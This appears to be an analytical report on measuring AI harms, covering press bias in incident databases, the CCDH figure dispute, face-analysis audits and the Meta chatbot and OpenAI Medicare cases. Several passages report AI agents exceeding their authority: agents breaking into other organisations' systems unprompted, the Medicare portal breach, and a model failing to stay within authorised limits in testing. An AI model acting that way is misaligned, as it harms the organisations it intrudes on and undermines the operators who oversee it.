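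recorded = actual × share reported × share of reported incidents that editors find

Suppose two countries each have 100 AI incidents. In the first, the press reports 40 of them and the editors of an incident database find 90% of those, so the database records 36. The second has fewer technology reporters, and they write in a language the editors don't read. If the press there reports 10 incidents and the editors find 30% of those, the database records three. The first country then appears to have 12 times as many incidents as the second.

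Fermiano and Goerg's study, carried out between June and September 2024, suggests that coverage of AI is unequal. The 12 experts they interviewed thought reporters looked for AI stories mostly around Silicon Valley and a few other business centres. Of the 90 journalists they surveyed, 81% thought the media covered AI too little. In Asia, 27 of the 28 respondents (96%) thought so. The survey had only seven respondents from South America, so it can't support similar conclusions about every continent.

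Coverage depends on a story's subject as much as its location. Of the journalists, 68% named misinformation among the AI topics that the media covered most, and 51% named industry breakthroughs. Only 6% named welfare systems, and 1% named border control and migration. People who depend on benefits or are trying to cross a border rarely have a lawyer or a contact in a newsroom.

In 1965 Johan Galtung and Mari Ruge suggested that foreign events were more likely to become news if they were sudden, easy to interpret, and involved powerful countries or individuals. A chatbot's part in one death fits that description better than a slow rise in wrongly refused benefits. Readers also respond more to a person than to a number. In a 2007 experiment by Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, people gave about twice as much to a named hungry girl in Mali as to a campaign described with statistics about millions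 of people.

Some AI incidents attract far more reports than others. The AI Incident Database's *Journalists* page lists 33 reports on the alleged use of Graphite spyware against journalists and aid workers, but three on a facial recognition system that authorities in the Chinese province of Henan reportedly commissioned to track journalists and foreign students. It lists two on a Kenyan court's finding that the country's public broadcaster violated its employees' privacy with compulsory facial recognition, although a court ruling is better evidence than many incidents in the database have. The spyware case involved several countries, so some of the difference is reasonable, but the number of reports is not a reliable measure of harm.

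Adams and colleagues tried to reduce this dependence on the press by recruiting a researcher for each of 135 countries. The researchers answered up to 382 questions about the period from November 2023 to September 2025, and the team checked and compiled 68,138 data points. This brought in evidence from places that English-language databases often miss, but only from countries where the team could find a suitable researcher.

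Local researchers also can't report what nobody has documented. The index lists evidence of unacceptable government uses of AI, such as biometric surveillance or social scoring, in 35 countries, including Canada, Germany and the Netherlands. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that open countries may look worse because their misconduct is easier to discover, while countries with weak civil society may look clean. Only 36 of the 135 countries had working arrangements for civil society groups to take part in AI governance.

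Press bias can affect even a careful study. Adams and colleagues cite a 46% increase in incidents in the AI Incident Database in 2025 as evidence of growing risk. Harm probably did increase as more people used AI, but the count would also have grown if reporters had become more interested in AI harms.

An outsider can estimate how many incidents a database misses by comparing it with a source that doesn't depend on reporters. Suppose the database lists 40 incidents in a country, a search of court records and regulators' files finds 25, and five appear in both. The database has a fifth of the 25, so the total may be about 40 ÷ 0.2, or 200. The method assumes that an incident in one source is no more likely than any other to appear in the second. In practice, lawsuits attract reporters, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

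### The charge of exaggeration

A sceptic could argue that incentives to exaggerate AI harms are a more serious problem than patchy coverage. Reporters gain readers from frightening stories, campaigners gain donations, and politicians gain publicity by responding, but none of them benefits from saying that a problem is small. Regulators may then spend years on rare but shocking cases while common harms continue, and people may avoid tools that would have helped them.

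CCDH's best-known report was about social media rather than AI. In March 2021 the group said that 12 people were responsible for 65% of the anti-vaccine content in a sample from Facebook and Twitter. That July, the White House press secretary repeated the figure as though it described social media as a whole. One of the 12, sayerji, says that he lost accounts as a result. In *A Constitutional Self-Study on Transnational Censorship*, he writes that Facebook's owner found the report had overstated the group of 12's reach by a factor of about 1,300, that several news outlets published corrections, and that YouTube apologised and restored three of his accounts.

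The factor of 1,300 is misleading too. Facebook said in August 2021 that the 12 accounted for about 0.05% of views of vaccine-related content, and dividing CCDH's 65% by that figure gives 1,300. But CCDH measured a share of anti-vaccine posts in its sample, while Facebook measured a share of views of all vaccine content, including advice from health authorities. The 12 could have produced most of the anti-vaccine posts and still had a tiny share of those views.

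Facebook's better criticism was that CCDH's analysis of its platform rested on 483 pieces of content from only 30 groups. A sample chosen that way could not support a claim about the whole of Facebook. The critics are right that officials helped spread an advocacy group's striking number much more widely than its evidence justified. But only Facebook had the data to produce a better number, and it didn't publish the share of anti-vaccine views that would have settled the argument.

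Reporters have also spread false stories about AI. In June 2023, news outlets around the world reported that an AI-controlled drone had killed its human operator in a US Air Force simulation. The colonel who had told the story at a conference later said he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment. A call to the Air Force before publication would probably have prevented the error.

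The claim that coverage steers regulators towards the wrong risks is harder to prove. If it were true of national policy, heavily covered topics should have many more rules than neglected ones. In the Pulitzer Center study, 68% of journalists named misinformation, the most common topic, while 26% named labour rights and 12% named environmental effects. In the global index, 36% of countries had a framework on AI-driven misinformation and violence, 29% had one on labour rights and 27% had one on environmental effects. Press attention varied far more across these topics than policy did, though the two studies cover different places and their categories don't match exactly.

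The press probably has more influence over which cases officials investigate. The Federal Trade Commission questioned seven companies about companion chatbots four weeks after Reuters published Meta's chatbot rules. No leaked document has drawn the same attention to a slightly biased credit model. In these cases, sceptics have a good argument that coverage skews priorities, even when every fact in the story is correct.

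Much AI coverage errs in the other direction, however. Fermiano and Goerg counted English-language news stories from August 2022 to July 2024 and found about 17 times as many that mentioned AI and technology as mentioned AI and bias. This measure is crude, because a story about a wrongful arrest may never use the word "bias". The experts they interviewed also complained that reporters often repeated companies' claims without checking them. Critics of AI were the largest group among these experts, so they may have noticed overly favourable coverage more readily than alarmist coverage. Still, reporters who rely on company announcements for much of their material are likely to exaggerate AI's benefits too.

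Some of those experts also thought that reporters paid too much attention to speculative dangers from future AI and too little to present harms such as discrimination. That advice looks less safe after 2026, when AI agents broke into other organisations' systems without being told to. The break-ins were far less serious than the catastrophes the experts had in mind, but a regulator who had dismissed the whole subject as hype would have been badly prepared for them.

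Officials can use press reports while correcting for uneven coverage. A regulator could reserve a fixed share of its investigators' time for randomly chosen complaints, including ones no newspaper has covered. When a campaigner cites a percentage, officials should first ask what it is a percentage of.

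## Judging whether an intervention worked

An editor can call a story a success because millions of people read it, even if the person it was about received nothing and the product behaves as it did before. Exposing an AI harm can lead to at least six outcomes, and a case may achieve only some of them. The waiting times in the table are rough judgements.

| Outcome | Evidence that would establish it | What people mistake for it | When to look |
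|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Several outlets confirm the main facts for themselves | Many copies of one story | After a week or two |
| Acknowledgement | The developer confirms what happened | A denial, or a promise to look into it | After a month |
| Fix | An outsider runs the same test before and after the change | An announcement of new safeguards | After one month and six months, and with each new model |
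| Redress | The people harmed confirm what they received | A fine paid to the state | After one to three years, if they have to sue |
| Binding rule | A law or order in force that somebody can enforce | A bill, a recommendation or a voluntary pledge | After one to three years |
| No recurrence | Continued testing and monitoring find no repeat | Silence in the press | Depends on how often the harm used to occur |

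These outcomes don't always come in the same order. Meta changed its chatbot rules before Reuters published anything about them. A company that expects a lawsuit may fix a product quietly and never admit the fault, because an admission could help the plaintiff.

It takes the longest to establish that a harm has stopped. If a type of incident used to occur at random r times a year, the chance of seeing none for t years, even though nothing has improved, is:

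e^(−rt)

If an incident used to happen twice a year, there would be a 37% chance of seeing none for six months even if nothing had changed. That chance falls to 5% after 18 months. The observer should also add the time it usually takes to discover such an incident, which was up to 54 days for OpenAI's breach of the Medicare portal. Tests can give an answer sooner. If a chatbot passes all of n independent tests, its true failure rate is probably below 3/n, so after 300 passes the rate is probably below 1% for the prompts tested.

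### What usually follows a recorded incident

Two studies from 2025 examined what happened after hundreds of AI incidents. Xiao and colleagues studied all 1,060 complete entries submitted before December 2024 to the AIAAIC repository, a public, volunteer-maintained collection of AI incidents. They read 200 incidents that had led to concrete action and identified ten types of response. They then used GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, to record the responses to every incident, and who was responsible for them, from the incident's summary and linked articles. In a check on 200 incidents, the model's labels matched those of human coders for 87% of the responses and 79% of the people or organisations behind them.

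| Response | Incidents | Share of 1,060 |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement by the party responsible | 541 | 51% |
| Investigation | 357 | 34% |
| Lawsuit | 176 | 17% |
| Removal of content or recall of a product | 121 | 11% |
| Fine, criminal charge or other penalty | 114 | 11% |
| Change to the system's design | 112 | 11% |
| Public outcry | 95 | 9% |
| New law or policy | 79 | 7% |
| Compensation | 65 | 6% |
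| End of a product or feature | 47 | 4% |

The first row exaggerates how often companies admit a harm, because it includes denials, such as Tesla's release of vehicle logs to suggest that a driver had caused a crash. The smaller counts may also contain many errors. If the model wrongly recorded compensation in 3% of the incidents that had none, about 30 of the 65 cases would be mistakes. Xiao and colleagues also give two figures for the share of incidents that led to reform, 28% and 22%, possibly because only one includes product removals, which they classify as reform in one place and as remedy in another.

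Affected people mostly appeared as complainants. Harmed users sued in 84 incidents and joined public outcry in 28, but the researchers found none who had helped redesign a product or change a policy. The researchers write that regulators and advocacy groups started lawsuits more often than affected people did, but their counts show the opposite. Advocacy groups sued in 44 incidents and regulators in 23, fewer combined than harmed users. Journalists investigated 77 incidents. These outsiders helped expose harms but seldom had a say in the remedy.

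In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) studied responsibility in the 962 incidents and 4,743 related reports that the AI Incident Database held in March 2025. Two of the researchers labelled by hand whom each incident had harmed. They also sorted the incidents by whether the system's developer and deployer were known. The database's editors had been tagging official responses since 2023, and the researchers read all 638 reports on the 48 incidents tagged this way.

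Only five of the 163 reports tagged as responses were statements that a developer or deployer issued on its own initiative. The rest quoted a company's answer to a reporter or regulator, or recorded the reactions of victims, parents and legislators. Companies rarely acknowledge incidents in their filings either. Chincholikar and Chawla found specific disclosures of only four incidents out of 307.

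Richards and colleagues conclude that knowing who is responsible does not make a response more likely. One organisation had both developed and deployed the system in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a tagged response. That is about 16 incidents where one would expect 22, a gap that chance could explain. Nobody knew who had developed or deployed the system in 9.4% of all incidents, but in 29% of those with a response. This comparison provides little evidence about companies, because when nobody knows who built a system, the tagged reports can only record other people's reactions.

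The researchers also found tentative signs that companies respond more seriously to organisations than to individuals. Microsoft published a blog post after its chatbot Tay posted racist messages to Twitter users in 2016, but it opened an inquiry within a month when another of its AI systems harmed an organisation. People harmed by government systems did poorly. The researchers found only one case in which a government body responded. Detroit's police announced safeguards for facial recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit.

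Affected people had much more influence in Westfield, New Jersey, where AI-generated nude images of high school students circulated in 2023. Parents organised meetings and demanded action from the school. A 14-year-old who said she was among the victims started a charity and went to Washington with her mother to lobby for a law. New Jersey made such images a crime in April 2025, about 18 months after the school learned of them. The family was unusually energetic and had a story that reporters wanted to tell, so other victims can't count on the same result.

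Both studies depend on public reports, mostly from the press, so they miss private apologies, confidential settlements and unannounced repairs. They can show which outcomes reach the public record, but not whether a reporter or an NGO caused any of them.

### Comparing companies that auditors named with others

Face-analysis software provided an unusually good test of whether an intervention caused a change. In 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how well products from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the Chinese company that sells Face++, could identify a person's gender. They used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. All three products made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. The researchers sent each company its results in December 2017 without naming the other two, and published all three names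 in February 2018.

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the first audit's test on the same photographs in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Error for darker women, May 2017 | Error for darker women, August 2018 | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.2% | 0.5% |
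| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 9.9% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | — | 22.5% | — | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | — | 31.4% | — | 8.7% |

Amazon and Kairos, which the audit had not named, both made more mistakes in 2018 than any of the three companies it had named. This suggests that the named companies' gains were not just part of a general improvement in the technology, which should have helped Amazon and Kairos too. All three named companies had released new versions within 190 days of receiving the results, and IBM and Microsoft mentioned the audit when they announced theirs. The largest differences are unlikely to be due to chance. The photographs included about 270 darker-skinned women, so Amazon's figure has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points.

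The main weakness is that nobody had run this test on Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved just as quickly from a worse starting point. The comparison also covers only five companies, and the researchers did not randomly choose which ones to name. IBM released its new version 66 days after receiving the results, so it may have started work before the audit. Kairos, however, had responded publicly to the first audit without being named in it. If the audit also led Kairos to improve its product, the comparison would understate the audit's effect.

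IBM's own figures show why an outsider should repeat the test. When IBM replicated the audit, it reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17%. IBM had counted only the answers its software gave with more than 99% confidence.

*Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020), a later audit, tested whether the improvement extended to other tasks. In October 2019, the researchers tested software from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai on photographs of 80 celebrities. Earlier public audits had covered Microsoft and Amazon but not Clarifai. When the software identified gender, the gap in accuracy between the groups with the best and worst results was 0.25 percentage points for Microsoft, 0.5 for Amazon and 19.1 for Clarifai. But when it estimated age, which the earlier audits had not tested, Microsoft and Amazon both had gaps of about 29 points.

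Raji and colleagues suggest that public audits may lead companies to repair only what the auditors test. The evidence isn't entirely consistent, since Clarifai's gap on age was just 11 points, but it gives outsiders a good reason to test for related failures as well as the original one. If a company stops its chatbot from flirting with teenagers, for instance, a tester could also check what it tells them about dieting.

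No published study appears to have made a similar comparison for harms from current general-purpose models. AI Forensics sampled Grok's images before and after X restricted them, but did not track another company's image generator over the same weeks. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index has scored named developers since 2023. The average score rose from 37 out of 100 that year to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025. The index measures what companies disclose rather than what their models do, and its method changed between editions.

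Such a comparison would also have to be quick. The Federal Trade Commission was questioning Meta's main competitors within four weeks of the Reuters report, so they came under pressure too. A newsroom could run the same prompts on several companies' chatbots before publishing a story about one of them, and again a week later. But if it found the same failure in the other chatbots, it would have good reason to name those companies too, and they could no longer serve as a comparison.

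### Deciding who deserves credit

Without a comparison group, the order of events gives some evidence of what caused a change. The evidence that Reuters's story prompted Meta's first rule change is strong, because no official had yet acted on the story. It is weaker for the restrictions Meta announced on 29 August 2025, because several officials were pressing the company by then.

A developer that says it had already planned a fix may be telling the truth, but it also has a reason to say so falsely if it doesn't want to encourage its critics. Dated design documents or work orders could show whether the fix was already planned, and an embedded evaluator or a regulator could ask to see them. NGOs have an incentive to claim credit for a fix, since donors like to hear that their money changed something.

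New laws raise the same problem. In October 2025, two months after the Reuters report, California adopted a law on companion chatbots that includes protections for minors. But a state senator had introduced the bill in January, so the report can at most have helped it pass. Australia's government created an Office of AI in July 2026 to oversee the design of national standards, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*. OpenAI did not tell the federal government about the Medicare breach until two months later, so the breach did not start the government's plans, though it probably made them stricter or faster.

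Two events that happen close together can also suggest a link that isn't there. Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, a Romanian report that draws on the BBC, notes that OpenAI postponed a new model over safety concerns a few days after the Australian hacks became public. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in OpenAI's own tests. Those results could have led OpenAI to postpone the release even if Australia had never complained.

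Often no single actor deserves all the credit. Suppose a company has a 10% chance of fixing a chatbot under no pressure, 30% after a news story alone, 20% after a subpoena alone and 80% after both. Removing the story would lower the chance by 60 percentage points and removing the subpoena would lower it by 50, although the two together raise it by only 70. The reporter and the official can each truthfully say that the fix probably wouldn't have happened without them, but a funder who adds up their claims will count part of the success twice.

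### Scoring the Meta and Medicare cases

The table gives the outcomes known by early December 2026, whatever caused them.

| Outcome | Reuters report on Meta | Medicare breach |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Yes | Yes |
| Acknowledgement | Yes; Meta confirmed the document and called the examples errors | Yes, but late; OpenAI apologised |
| Fix | Partial; Meta changed its rules and said it would suspend teenagers' access to AI characters, but no independent test from before and after is public | Partial; the agency worked on the portal's weakness, but nobody outside OpenAI has verified changes to its agents |
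| Redress | None known | An apology, but no known payment |
| Binding rule | No federal law known; California's law began as a bill before the report | Not yet; the government plans a bill for 2027 |
| No recurrence | Unknown | Too early to tell |

Neither case has led to redress. OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had seen patients' records, so individual Australians may have nothing to claim, though the agency could ask OpenAI to pay for the repairs. HeadTopics reports that OpenAI is not expected to face any consequences. Meta's rules did not identify a particular harmed child, so publishing them was unlikely to lead directly to compensation.

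Some reports on Australia described planned rules as if they were already in force. The Czech article *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, in Computertrends, says that the measures the government adopted oblige AI companies to report incidents immediately, but then explains that the measures will go into a bill next year and that disclosure is still voluntary. Anyone assessing the case in 2027 should check whether Parliament has passed the bill, how many days it gives companies to report, and whether the new regulator has used its powers.

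OpenAI has at least put money into finding past incidents. The week before it appeared at the Australian inquiry, it said its review was costing more than US$500,000 a day, according to Information Age. The spending is evidence of effort, but the review may increase the number of known incidents for a while even if the agents are behaving better.

Notification speed is easier to measure than the number of breaches. OpenAI says it no longer waits to understand an incident fully before notifying those affected. If it published the dates when it discovered each incident and notified each organisation, outsiders could check whether notification had become faster.
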